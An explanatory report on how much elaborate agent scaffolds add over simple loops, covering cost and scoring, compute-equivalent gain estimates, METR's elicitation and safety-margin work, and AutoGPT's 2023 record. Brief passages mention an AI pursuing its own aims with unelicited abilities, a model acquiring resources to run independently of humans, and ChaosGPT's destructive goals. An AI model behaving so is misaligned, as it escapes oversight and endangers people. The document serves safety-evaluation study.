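# How much elaborate agent scaffolds add over simple baselines

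## Agent scaffolds, simple baselines and the question in dispute

An agent scaffold is the software around a language model that turns it into an agent. It includes the prompts, the tools, the control loop, the memory and the rules for stopping. The model takes in text and produces text. When a product such as Claude Code or Codex (the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI) repairs a program, the scaffold opens the files, runs the tests and feeds the results back to the model. Some scaffolds have a core of about a hundred lines of code, while others run to more than a million. People disagree about how much better a model performs with an elaborate scaffold than with a simple one. The answer affects how far anyone can rely on pre-release tests of a model's abilities.

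Many 2026 papers call an agent scaffold a "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, uses the formula "agent = model + harness" and treats "scaffold" and "harness" as near-synonyms. An "evaluation harness", however, is the software that gives tasks to a finished agent and grades the results.

### One coding task, with and without a scaffold

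*Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (Valente, 2026) presents a deliberately minimal coding agent called Ark and ten practice tasks set in a toy online shop written in Python. One task is to make the shop reject any order that has no customer or no products.

A language model given that request on its own returns text, which may well contain a plausible function. But the model has no access to the shop's files, so it has to guess how the shop stores an order, and nothing runs the code to see whether it works. The model also keeps nothing between calls, so the caller has to send all the relevant material each time. A user could do the scaffold's job by hand by pasting in the files, running the tests and pasting back the errors.

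Ark automates this with an 18-line loop. On each pass it sends the model a 33-line system prompt, the task, a summary of the files read and searches made so far, and the four most recent steps. The model must reply in a fixed form, with a brief thought, the name of one tool, and the input for that tool. Ark offers five tools, which list files, read a file, search for text, run the tests, and finish. It runs the requested tool, stores the output in its memory, and starts the next pass. On the shop task, a run might list the files, read the two that create and validate orders, run the tests, and then finish with a patch, which is a list of lines to remove and add. Ark checks that the patch is well formed and applies it once the user agrees. If the model never calls "finish", the loop stops after a fixed number of passes.

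This is a simple loop, often called ReAct (for "reason and act"). *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design by Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), divides a scaffold's work into six jobs: presenting observations, choosing what goes into the model's context, controlling the loop, carrying out actions, storing state, and verifying results. Ark does some version of all six.

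Given the same request, an elaborate scaffold calls the model as a planner before opening any file, to break the job into steps: find where the shop creates orders, find the existing checks, write a test that fails, make the change, and look for other code that depends on it. A long-term memory supplies notes from earlier sessions, perhaps that the shop's code uses one particular type of error for bad input. The scaffold gives the searching to a sub-agent, a second loop with its own instructions and an empty history, which returns only a short report. Another sub-agent writes several candidate patches. A critic, which is also a model call, picks one of them or sends back objections for another round.

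Real systems use all of these parts, though seldom all in one. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and found that 11 of them combine several control structures. Agentless generates 20 candidate patches by default and takes a majority vote. DARS-Agent branches at certain steps and uses a model as a critic to choose between the branches. Moatless Tools can run Monte Carlo tree search, a method also used in game-playing programs such as AlphaGo, which uses scores from later steps to update the scores of earlier ones and redirect the search. Outside coding, Seong, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe a web-browsing agent with a planner, a grounder, a reflector and a summarizer in *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build*.

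Here, an "elaborate" scaffold is one with extra components for solving the task, such as planners, critics and sub-agents. The amount of code is a poor measure of this. Barbaste and colleagues report that most of the code in production systems handles things like safety, user experience and extensibility, which have little to do with whether the agent completes a task. Planners, critics and sub-agents are mostly further calls to a language model, often the same one under a different prompt. An elaborate scaffold therefore usually makes more model calls than a simple loop, and the extra calls could raise the success rate whatever the design.

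Ark's attempt at the shop task shows the kind of failure that machinery is meant to prevent. The patch passed every test Ark could run but failed a hidden one, because a customer record with no identification field triggered the wrong type of error. A critic might have caught this, but a second attempt by the same simple loop might have too, at much lower cost. The critic might also have missed the problem, since it is the same model that missed it the first time. Reasoning about the design can't settle which of these would have happened, so experiments are needed.

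### Three comparisons that people confuse

The statement "scaffolding helps a lot" can rest on any of three comparisons, and they have little to do with one another.

One comparison is between a tool-using loop and a bare model. Only the loop can read the shop's files and run its tests. The gap on this kind of work is bound to be large, because a model that never receives the code can hardly repair it.

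Another comparison is between an elaborate scaffold and a simple loop. Both can read the files and run the tests, but they organise the work differently. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) likewise distinguishes access to computational tools from the organisation and control of their use.

The remaining comparison is between a new scaffold and last year's. The new one has had another year of engineering, with better tool descriptions, better handling of long histories and fixes for known failures, but it isn't necessarily more elaborate and may even be simpler. This comparison is easy to get wrong because new scaffolds tend to come out alongside new models, and when they do, a higher score can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

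Sceptics claim that elaborate scaffolds add little over simple loops, and that new scaffolds add little over last year's when the model stays the same. They can still accept that a model with a command line vastly outperforms one without. A measurement of how much tools add is therefore not evidence of how much planners and critics add.

A fair test of the sceptical claim needs a simple baseline, meaning the cheapest reasonable alternative to the elaborate scaffold. For a self-contained programming puzzle, this may be one model call or a retry baseline, which calls the same model until an answer passes the available tests or the attempts run out. For repairs to a whole code repository, it is normally a simple loop. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024), in *AI Agents That Matter*, argue that without such baselines nobody can tell whether a gain came from clever design or just from repetition.

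### How agents are scored

Agents are usually scored by the share of tasks they pass. In Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a task is a single test with defined inputs and success criteria, a trial is one attempt at it, and a grader is the logic that scores the attempt. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, takes its tasks from real problem reports on public Python projects. An attempt passes only if it makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The benchmark has 500 tasks, so passing 10 more raises an agent's score by 2 percentage points.

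Cost per task is the money spent on model calls divided by the number of tasks attempted. Cost per solved task combines the two measures. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) defines it for a single problem. If one attempt costs C on average and succeeds with probability R, then independent attempts take 1/R tries on average to produce a success, so the expected price of a correct solution is

C / R

and it is infinite when R is zero. For a whole benchmark the practical version is total spending divided by the number of tasks solved.

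A hypothetical example shows why comparisons need to account for cost. Suppose a simple loop costs $0.20 per task and passes 50 tasks out of 100, while an elaborate scaffold costs $1.00 per task and passes 60. The simple loop spends $20, or $0.40 per solved task. The elaborate scaffold spends $100, or about $1.67 per solved task, and each of its ten extra successes costs an additional $8. If the simple loop retries its 50 failed tasks for another $10 and solves ten of them, it matches the elaborate scaffold for a total of $30. This assumes that a test can identify which tasks failed. A table of success rates alone would show the elaborate scaffold ten points ahead and omit the difference in cost. A cost-controlled comparison accounts for that difference by reporting spending beside success or holding spending equal.

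Repeated attempts also make the term "success rate" ambiguous. If an agent passes a task with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts (pass@k) is 1 − (1 − p)^k, and the chance that all k succeed (pass^k) is p^k. With three attempts, an agent whose p is 75% has a pass@k of about 98% and a pass^k of about 42%.

Two runs of the same agent on the same task often end differently. Models normally choose each token (a word or piece of a word) partly at random. Setting that randomness to zero does not remove the variation, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) explain in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, because the hardware and software that run the model introduce small numerical differences. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) adds ambiguous task descriptions, timeouts and delays in outside services to the list of causes. Small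 differences then grow because each step in the agent's loop depends on the steps before it. If one run opens the validation file first and puts the new check there, while another opens the order file first, they may write quite different patches. A rerun can therefore move a benchmark score by a few points, which is as large as many of the improvements reported for new scaffolds. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that choosing the best of several runs after seeing the results makes the problem worse, because a lucky run can then be mistaken for a better agent.

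The last term, a held-out task, means one that the builders of a scaffold did not use while building it. Hidden tests check the answer to a task more thoroughly, but they don't make the task held-out, because the builders may have worked on it for weeks. Ark's system prompt shows how a scaffold comes to fit its tasks. It began at 13 lines and grew as Valente observed failures. For instance, when the model produced patches for files it had never read, he added a rule that it must read a file before changing it. That rule would probably help on any task, but others added in the same way might help only on the tasks that prompted them, and only held-out tasks can separate the two kinds. Kapoor and colleagues stress that how different the held-out tasks need to be depends on what the builders claim, so an agent advertised for any kind of work needs a harder test than one meant for a single job.

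### The dispute

Before releasing a model, a developer or an outside evaluator assesses what it can do with a particular scaffold. Other people build better scaffolds after the release, and the dispute is over how far these can raise the same model's capabilities above the assessed level. Some people worry that the increase could be large, so that a model judged safe at release could become dangerous within months without any change to the model itself. Guo and colleagues give a general reason to expect large effects. They hold that an agent's success comes from the interaction of model and scaffold, and that changing the scaffold can improve results while the model stays fixed. Sceptics think that a competent assessor already has a simple loop with good tools, and that later refinements add little to it. Kapoor and colleagues support this doubt, arguing that leading agents had become needlessly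 complex and that researchers had drawn mistaken conclusions about where the gains came from.

Much depends on how thorough the original assessor was at elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full capability in a test. If the assessor did too little, others may later find capabilities the test missed. If the assessor tested a bare model, the result includes none of the benefit of tools, and sceptics and worriers should agree that the assessed level is too low.

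Scaffolding is only one source of post-release gain, which is any capability that a fixed, already released model acquires later through scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning or more spending on inference (running the model). If plain retrying matches an elaborate scaffold, that counts against the scaffold's design. But the model's capability may still have been assessed as too low, because anyone with money and a way to recognise a correct answer can retry.

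The two sides carry different burdens of proof. One well-run experiment with a large gain proves that large gains are possible, at least for that model and those tasks, but a hundred experiments with no gain show only that those hundred scaffolds didn't help. Of the several kinds of evidence, only records of released models over time measure post-release gain directly.

| Evidence | What it can show in principle | What it leaves open |
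|---|---|---|
| Published estimates of the gain from scaffolding | How large the claimed effect is | Whether the starting point was a bare model or a simple loop |
| The case of AutoGPT, an open-source program of 2023 that ran a model in a loop towards a user's goal | How a famous scaffold's results compared with the claims for it | Whether later scaffolds and models behave the same way |
| Comparisons with retry baselines | Whether repeated model calls alone explain a gain | What happens where no test can identify a correct answer |
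| Tests of single components and of multi-agent designs | What a planner, a critic or a team of agents contributes | Whether parts that fail alone work in combination |
| Scaffold swaps, with the model and tasks held fixed | The full difference between two scaffolds | Which part made the difference, and whether a better scaffold exists |
| Tests of transfer | Whether a gain survives on new tasks or with another model | How the scaffold would fare on work unlike any of the tests |
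| Released models followed over time | How much capability a fixed model gained after release | How much of the gain came from scaffolds, and how much from spending, tools or fine-tuning |

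## Estimates that later scaffolding adds a great deal

Few organisations can afford to train a leading model, but improving a finished one is cheap, so many more people can try. Accounts that worry about later scaffolding start from this difference. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) estimated that training GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, cost around $50 million in computing. They reviewed methods for improving a model after this initial training, which they call post-training enhancements, and found that any extra training these needed typically cost less than 1% as much as the original. Their five types are scaffolding, tools, prompting, ways of choosing among candidate answers, and better data for fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specialised set of examples.

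### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers test different enhancements on different benchmarks, and ten points on a maths test aren't comparable with ten points on a general-knowledge quiz. Davidson and colleagues therefore convert every gain into training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on some benchmark, and the same model with an enhancement has the higher score p*. Let C′ be the compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach p*. The compute-equivalent gain is then

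C′ / C

A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raised the score as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, not that the score is five times higher.

Davidson and colleagues' main figure for an agent scaffold is for Language Agent Tree Search (LATS). LATS lets a model try actions such as running its own code, explores several branches of possible actions, and uses the results and the model's judgement to decide which branch to pursue. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, GPT-3.5 with LATS beat GPT-4 with a plain prompt containing a few solved examples. Common estimates put the training of GPT-3.5 at about 2 × 10^24 operations and that of GPT-4 at about 2 × 10^25, or 10 times as many. Because GPT-3.5 won outright, Davidson and colleagues report the gain as "more than 10". However, they estimate that LATS used 80 times as much computation per problem as a single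 direct answer, because it considered five options at each of up to eight levels and called the model twice for each option.

Their results by type look like this:

| Type of enhancement | Compute-equivalent gains in the review | Cost of running, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Tools (search, calculator, web browser, text retrieval) | More than 13 to more than 43 on the best benchmarks, none on some others | About 1 |
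| Prompting (solved examples, step-by-step reasoning) | More than 9 to more than 26 on the best benchmarks | About 5 to 50 |
| Scaffolding | More than 10, from LATS on HumanEval | About 80 |
| Choosing among candidate answers | About 6 to more than 26 | 1 to 200 |
| Fine-tuning data and methods | About 5 on science benchmarks, more than 3,900 for following instructions as human raters judged it | Usually 1 |

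The scaffolding row has the least evidence behind it. Davidson and colleagues found too little data to calculate a gain for two other reasoning and programming scaffolds, Tree of Thoughts and Parsel. The measure doesn't make sense for many agents, because no amount of training lets a model without scaffolding browse the web or operate laboratory equipment. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing agent designs with each other instead, but they found few studies that allowed this.

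Davidson and colleagues give only one compute-equivalent gain for an elaborate scaffold over a simple loop, on the question-answering benchmark HotpotQA. The simple loop scored 32 and LATS, the elaborate scaffold, scored 71, a difference of 39 points. Moving from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without a scaffold added 15 points for roughly ten times the compute. If every further tenfold increase added 15 points, LATS would match the gain from 10^(39/15), or about 400, times the compute. Davidson and colleagues call this estimate very uncertain because they fitted the trend to two data points, and they leave it out of their summary table.

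The method also tends to make enhancements look good. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and instead took results from the papers that introduced each enhancement. Where a benchmark offered several comparisons, they generally kept the one with the largest gain. They warn that inventors may pick benchmarks on which their inventions do well, and that a high figure may simply reflect how little extra training helps on that benchmark. They calculated a figure of 1.2 million for a maths model with better data and majority voting, and thought some of the estimates in that set were implausibly high.

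The estimated gain from step-by-step reasoning, also called chain of thought, depends heavily on the comparison used. The figure of more than 9 comes from Google's PaLM models, and the largest of these had too little training for its size. A fully trained large model would have scored higher, so the smaller model with chain of thought would have matched a smaller increase in compute. When Davidson and colleagues repeated the calculation with newer models from another study, they got gains of only 1.2 to 2 on seven of eight benchmarks. The eighth gave no meaningful figure because the larger model did worse than the smaller one. The newer benchmarks also involved less mathematics, where this kind of prompting helps most, so undertraining explains only part of the drop. The paper makes no similar correction for LATS, and its LATS figure depends on outsiders' guesses about how OpenAI trained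 two models.

### Unhobbling

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the idea its best-known form in *From GPT-4 to AGI* (2024), a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He uses the term "unhobbling" for changes that let a model use abilities it already has. He compares a model without such changes to a person who must answer a hard maths problem with the first thing that comes to mind. The same person would do far better with a scratchpad. These changes include fine-tuning on human feedback, chain of thought, scaffolding, tools, longer inputs and improvements to fine-tuning after release.

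He offers two pieces of evidence for scaffolding. One is that GPT-3.5 with a simple scaffold beats GPT-4 without one on HumanEval. The other is that GPT-4 alone solves about 2% of the problems in SWE-bench, the larger set that SWE-bench Verified is drawn from, while Devin, a commercial coding agent, solves 14% to 23%. Both compare an agent with a bare model, so neither measures what an elaborate scaffold adds to a simple loop.

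Aschenbrenner also cites the survey by Davidson and colleagues, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, and gives its typical range as 5 to 30 times the compute. Epoch AI's summary of the survey gives a narrower range of 5 to 20 times, for "some" enhancements. Aschenbrenner concedes that unhobbling is the hardest kind of progress to quantify, but he judges the gains to be roughly as large as those from bigger training runs.

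His last piece of evidence comes from METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. He reports that better fine-tuning, tools and scaffolding raised the success rate of agents built on the same underlying GPT-4 from 5% to nearly 40% on METR's tasks. METR (2024) published a breakdown that lets readers separate these causes. Its staff assembled 195 tasks in programming, system administration, research and question answering that they had not used in building their agents. GPT-4 without any fine-tuning solved 5% of them in a basic scaffold with a command line and Python. OpenAI's fine-tuned version of June 2023 solved 30% in the same kind of scaffold.

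METR's staff then improved the scaffold. They changed the tool-call format and added tools for structured reasoning, file editing, browsing and images. Finally, they had the model propose eight actions at every step and used a second model, which they had trained on almost 9,000 human ratings, to pick the best. The resulting agent scored 38%. METR credits OpenAI's fine-tuning with 26 points and its own work with 8, though the 8 points were not statistically significant. So about three-quarters of the rise that Aschenbrenner describes came from OpenAI's fine-tuning, and part of the remainder from training a model to rate actions.

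METR tentatively concluded that outsiders can't easily make a model much more capable once its developer has competently fine-tuned it to act as an agent. But METR had reasons to think it had underestimated the possible gains. It lacked full access to the model and left out some obvious techniques, and OpenAI may have put less effort into the tasks that matter most for danger than into ordinary ones. METR says in a guide to its evaluation materials that others could likely do significantly better, especially with access to the model's weights (the numbers learned in training). METR may also have overestimated the gains, because it picked tasks of about the right difficulty for its best agents, which can exaggerate differences between them.

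Aschenbrenner expected the larger gains to come later. He wrote that GPT-4 could use only hundreds of tokens of connected reasoning, which he likened to a few minutes of human thought, while millions of tokens would correspond to months. He cited a 2021 study of the board game Hex, in which about 16 times more computation during play could replace ten times more training. If language models behaved similarly, 10,000 times more thinking would be worth roughly 1,000 times more training. But he suggested achieving this through a small amount of further training, to teach the model to plan and correct its own mistakes. Such progress would reach the public mostly as a new model, which the developer can test before release, so it gives less reason to fear what outsiders will build around an old model.

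### Why a test result is a lower bound

In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute give a reason for worry that doesn't depend on the average gain. They argue that a test can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but not an upper bound. A model that completes a task has the ability, but a failure shows only that this attempt at elicitation failed, and evaluators have no principled method for telling whether a better attempt would succeed.

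Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for exploiting security flaws. In its original tests, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, flaws that let a program write data past the end of the memory set aside for it. A scaffold called Project Naptime then raised the same model's score to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several, so the original result greatly understated what the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart don't separate the effect of new tools from the effect of how the work was organised, so the jump is stronger evidence against careless testing than for elaborate scaffolds.

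Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) had already noted another reason for caution in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*: a model may later use newer models as tools. Evaluators cannot include those in a test before they exist.

Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced METR's measure of time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that a model completes half the time. They ran most models in a basic loop that carries out one command at a time. OpenAI's o1 seemed to struggle in that loop, so they gave it a scaffold called Triframe, in which the model proposes six actions, scores each twice, and takes the one with the best average. According to Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Kwa and colleagues spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models and did less tuning for the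 rest. They regard their figures as reasonable lower bounds, and acknowledge that proper elicitation can make a very large difference. Starace also cites a forecasting study by Pimpale and colleagues that lists Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 33% on SWE-bench Verified with low elicitation and 62.2% with high.

The lower-bound argument is logically sound, and a sceptic about scaffolds can accept it, but it doesn't establish how far the bound is from the true value. The gap was at least 66 points for GPT-4 Turbo on one class of security flaw, while METR's staff found a gap of 8 points when they worked on a fine-tuned GPT-4 that already had a basic loop. The care taken in the original test seems to explain a good part of the difference.

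Barnett and Thiergart also qualify their argument. To assess misuse, evaluators only have to be better at elicitation than the people who might misuse the model, and they can have advantages such as access to a version of the model without safety training. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluators meet this standard, and think it may be out of reach against a hostile state. They are more worried about a model that pursues its own aims, since it might use abilities that no human had elicited. They also predict, with great uncertainty, that future models may depend less on scaffolds than 2024 models did.

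### How evaluators allow for later gains

If a score is a lower bound, anyone relying on it should allow for later improvements. In METR's example evaluation protocol (2024), the evaluator measures the model, raises the score to account for further training or a stated number of months of elicitation, and compares the adjusted score with a danger threshold. For example, if a model has a time horizon of one hour and the evaluator thinks six months of other people's work could double it, the evaluator compares two hours with the threshold. The adjustment depends on the decision being made. A developer who intends to publish a model's weights has to allow for any fine-tuning that strangers might do, and can't withdraw the model afterwards. METR offered its 26-point and 8-point results as rough evidence for the size of such adjustments.

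A developer can also build the margin into the pass mark. Davidson and colleagues describe how Anthropic did this in its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. A model passed a dangerous task if it succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it reached the threshold for concern if it passed half the tasks. Protective measures would begin well before the model could do the tasks reliably. Davidson and colleagues think developers need less of a margin if they monitor how customers use a model and can cut off access. Those controls work only while the developer controls the weights.

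Repeated testing limits how much each margin must cover. In the scheme Barnett and Thiergart describe, each evaluation covers a certain amount of further development, and the developer tests again before going beyond it. Some company policies measure this development in "effective compute", which can count better algorithms and post-training enhancements as well as larger training runs. The first versions of Anthropic's policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework explicitly relied on such a buffer, and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework did so implicitly. Barnett and Thiergart object that the buffer works only if milder warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability. A new elicitation method could make both appear at once, between two scheduled tests.

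METR used a more formal projection in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model. It estimated the model's time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then generated many plausible pairs of values for the current horizon and the past growth rate of OpenAI's models. It projected each pair forward, allowing for the chance that OpenAI had used equally capable models internally before the release. The 97.5th percentile, which METR took as the worst case, was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most reasonable versions of the calculation would stay below 20 hours. It judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be too short for a model to speed up AI research tenfold, or to acquire and defend the resources it would need to run independently of humans.

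This margin is about five times the measured horizon, but it covers new training as well as better scaffolds, because METR was projecting the models that OpenAI might develop over the next six months. A gain from scaffolding would fit within the margin as long as total progress stayed on the historical trend, but METR says it could not rule out a break from that trend. The assessment also rested partly on OpenAI's assurance that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to drastically improve performance. METR tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's Codex, and neither appeared to beat the one it normally used.

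### What a margin has to cover

Combining enhancements makes it harder to estimate how far scaffolds can go. If one enhancement is worth 9 times the compute and another is worth 10, together they might be worth 90. Davidson and colleagues doubt this and expect diminishing returns when several enhancements serve the same task, but the highest figures in their review came from combinations, and they had too little data to settle the matter. Eli and Joel, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, extended the review for SaferAI, a risk-assessment group, hoping to find a trend over time. They concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that someone needed to run experiments, particularly on how well enhancements combine. They also listed problems with compute-equivalent gain as a measure and admitted that many of their inputs were uninformed guesses.

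Several of these criticisms have less force when the estimates are used to set a safety margin, which has to cover the worst case rather than the average gain across benchmarks. Someone who wants to misuse a model picks the task and needs only one scaffold that works on it. On this view, it is less of a fault to keep the largest gain for each benchmark, which is closer to what the margin must cover. Narrow gains matter if the field is dangerous. Cost is a weak protection too. Davidson and colleagues note that running a model for a single user remains extremely cheap next to training one, so an 80-fold increase may not deter a person who needs to succeed once.

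The reply doesn't fix the problem with the baselines, though. A margin is added to the score that the evaluator measured. If the evaluator already gave the model a command line, a loop and a generous budget, the measured score includes their benefit, and a margin that also includes it counts it twice. Neither Devin's rise from 2% nor the HumanEval result can therefore set the margin for such a test. METR's 8-point gain comes closest to what a margin should measure, because it shows how much further work on the scaffold added to a model that already had tools and a loop. But it comes from one team's work with GPT-4, on tasks that METR did not choose for their danger.

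## AutoGPT in 2023: what was claimed and what was measured

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Sixteen days later Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the video-game company Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT, a free program that ran GPT-4 in a loop to pursue a goal the user typed in. It is the best-known case of an outsider building a scaffold around an already public model. For a few weeks many people took it as proof that a scaffold could turn a chatbot into an independent worker. Success rates only began to appear in June, and they were much less impressive.

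### How it worked

The user gave the agent a name, a role and a goal, with up to five sub-goals. AutoGPT put these into a prompt along with a list of commands for searching the web, handling files, running code, generating images and managing stored notes. GPT-4 had to reply in a fixed format, with a thought, the reasoning behind it, a plan, a criticism of its own approach and one command to run next. AutoGPT showed this reply to the user, who could approve the command, approve several steps in advance, type feedback or stop the program. It then ran the command, saved the result and sent GPT-4 a new prompt.

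*Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023) reproduces one step from an agent assigned to build a to-do-list website with Vue, a programming framework. GPT-4's output contained a thought (check for a new version of Vue first), the reasoning behind it (the latest version would have bug fixes), a plan of three short items, and "None" under "criticism". The command was a Google search.

GPT-4 could take in about 8,000 tokens at a time, and a long job produces more than that. AutoGPT therefore stored earlier steps in a vector database, which holds texts as lists of numbers so that a program can search for passages by meaning. Before each step, it retrieved the stored passages closest to the current situation and added them to the prompt. It could also start other agents to handle parts of the job, but it ran them one at a time.

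AutoGPT, the most famous scaffold of 2023, was only mildly elaborate. Apart from the memory and these extra agents, it was close to a simple loop. The model wrote its plan and criticism as fields in a single reply, while a more elaborate scaffold would call a planner and a critic separately.

### Stars, demonstrations and alarm

GitHub, the site that hosts AutoGPT's code, lets users publicly bookmark a project by giving it a star. On 13 April Xiao reported that AutoGPT had collected 44,000 stars in seven days. VentureBeat soon reported 82,000, more than PyTorch, the standard library for training neural networks, had. Sequoia Capital, an investment firm, says AutoGPT reached 100,000 stars on 21 April. A surviving copy of the project's page, Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT*, describes an "experimental" application that would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set".

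Enthusiasts posted their results on Twitter. On 7 April Sully Omarr wrote that AutoGPT had built him a website in under three minutes and that soon nobody would need to code. On 26 April David Steen announced that his agent had swapped one cryptocurrency for another. Joshua Browder, chief executive of DoNotPay, whose app disputes charges for consumers, gave AutoGPT access to his bank account and email, and on 29 April he reported that he was $217.85 better off. According to *The insane promise*, a hands-on review New Atlas published about a month after AutoGPT's release, most of that money came from cancelled subscriptions and a complaint about aeroplane Wi-Fi. The reviewer suspected that DoNotPay's own app had handled most of this. He also found that the websites people were showing off tended to be a contact form on a coloured background.

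AutoGPT also alarmed people. In April an anonymous user set up a version called ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It reportedly looked up nuclear weapons and posted insults about humans on Twitter. Clara Shih, an executive at Salesforce, said AutoGPT illustrated both the power and the unknown risks of the technology, and advised businesses to keep a person in the loop. In *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, an article for Sequoia Capital, Dan Chen called the demonstrations "cherry-picked" and thought the popularity of agents had probably done more to spread fear of superintelligence than to bring it closer.

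### What early users found

The New Atlas reviewer's most successful agent looked for campfire songs. It chose five, replaced one without mentioning it, and saved lyrics and chords to a few files. It then started over and spent ten or more steps browsing music websites without adding anything. He stopped it after 94 requests. When he gave the same task to ChatGPT with a web-search extension, it returned a list of songs with links almost at once, but none of the links worked. His other agents did worse. One spent ten minutes on a birthday card and produced three short bullet points about how the card might look, and another got stuck repeating Google searches almost immediately.

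Xiao had collected similar complaints, including reports of agents that were still looping after a whole night. He also objected that AutoGPT couldn't save a successful series of steps for reuse, so someone who paid it to find a Christmas recipe would have to pay full price again for a Thanksgiving one.

Xiao estimated that a task on AutoGPT cost $14.40. He assumed 50 steps per task, each filling GPT-4's 8,000-token limit, with four-fifths of the tokens in the prompt. At 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand output tokens, each step cost 28.8 cents. Some runs cost much less. The song finder's 94 requests came to about 45 cents, or half a cent each. That would have paid for only about 160 tokens of GPT-4 prompt, hardly enough for AutoGPT's list of commands. Most of those requests probably went to the cheaper GPT-3.5, which AutoGPT also used, so some early users may have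 been disappointed by a weaker model than the one they thought they were using.

People disagreed about the cause of the loops. Xiao blamed both AutoGPT's narrow set of commands and GPT-4's poor ability to break a problem into parts. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed to the limited amount of text the model could take in. Other developers thought the agent repeated tasks because it had no record of having done them. Watching an agent loop isn't enough to tell whether the fault is in the scaffold, such as a missing command or a bad memory system, or in the model's reasoning.

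### The first scores

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He ran the AutoGPT loop with several models on two benchmarks, WebShop and ALFWorld. WebShop is a simulated shop with over a million products from Amazon. The agent receives a request, such as one for a faux-leather folding storage box of a certain size under a certain price, and succeeds only if it buys an item that meets every requirement. ALFWorld is a text game in which the agent does household jobs, such as heating a mug and putting it on the counter.

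With GPT-4, AutoGPT succeeded on 24% of 50 shopping requests and 48.5% of 134 household games. With GPT-3.5 in the same loop, it succeeded on 12% and 7.5%, and with Anthropic's Claude of that time, 14% and 8.2%. Changing only the model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 therefore raised success on the household games by about 41 percentage points. Vicuna, a small open model, scored zero on both because it couldn't produce replies in the required form.

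Yang and colleagues concluded that AutoGPT had potential for practical use because, with GPT-4, it beat smaller models that other researchers had trained specifically for these tasks. Those models scored 22.7% on the shopping and 30.6% on the games. AutoGPT's lead on the shopping was about one purchase in 50, although it was limited to 20 steps and its rival to 100. More importantly, Yang and colleagues did not run GPT-4 in a plainer loop, so their scores don't show whether the plan, the criticism or the memory helped. Their transcripts contain one case in which AutoGPT usefully rejected, in the criticism field, a suggestion to go back to the search page when a suitable towel was already on the screen, and another in which the field contained only "N/A".

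The test prompt also included one to three worked examples of each available action, which helped AutoGPT perform much better. It had performed poorly when the prompt only described the actions. *AutoGen* (2023), which introduces a rival framework of the same name, also reports difficulty instructing AutoGPT accurately on MiniWoB++, a set of small tasks in a web browser.

### GAIA

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a broader test, came out in November. Its 466 questions are simple but tedious for people, and each has one short answer that a program can check. An easy one asks how many patients enrolled in a certain clinical trial on acne, as listed on the website of the US National Institutes of Health. Level 1 questions need at most one tool and about five steps. Level 2 questions usually need several tools and five to ten steps, and Level 3 questions can need any number of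 tools and steps. Most of the answers don't appear on the internet in plain text, so an assistant has to find and combine information.

AutoGPT appears among the authors' affiliations, next to Meta and Hugging Face, so nobody can put its result down to hostile outsiders. The detailed scores in *GAIA* are as follows:

| System | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Minutes per Level 1 question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
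| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 Turbo alone | 13.0% | 5.5% | 0% | 0.24 |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 |
| GPT-4 with hand-picked plugins | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 |
| Humans | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 |

Mialon and colleagues call AutoGPT's results disappointing compared with GPT-4 alone, even at Level 1, the easiest level, although their table puts AutoGPT about five points ahead there. AutoGPT fell behind at Level 2. Across all levels, the scores imply that AutoGPT answered about 22 of the benchmark's 466 questions correctly and GPT-4 alone about 20. AutoGPT took 40 times as long on Level 1 questions. GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released the same month as the paper, answered about 32 correctly without a scaffold.

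This result is worse for AutoGPT than it looks, because AutoGPT could search the live web and GPT-4 alone could not. GPT-4 got most of its correct answers on web questions from facts in its training data, so AutoGPT should easily have answered more of them correctly.

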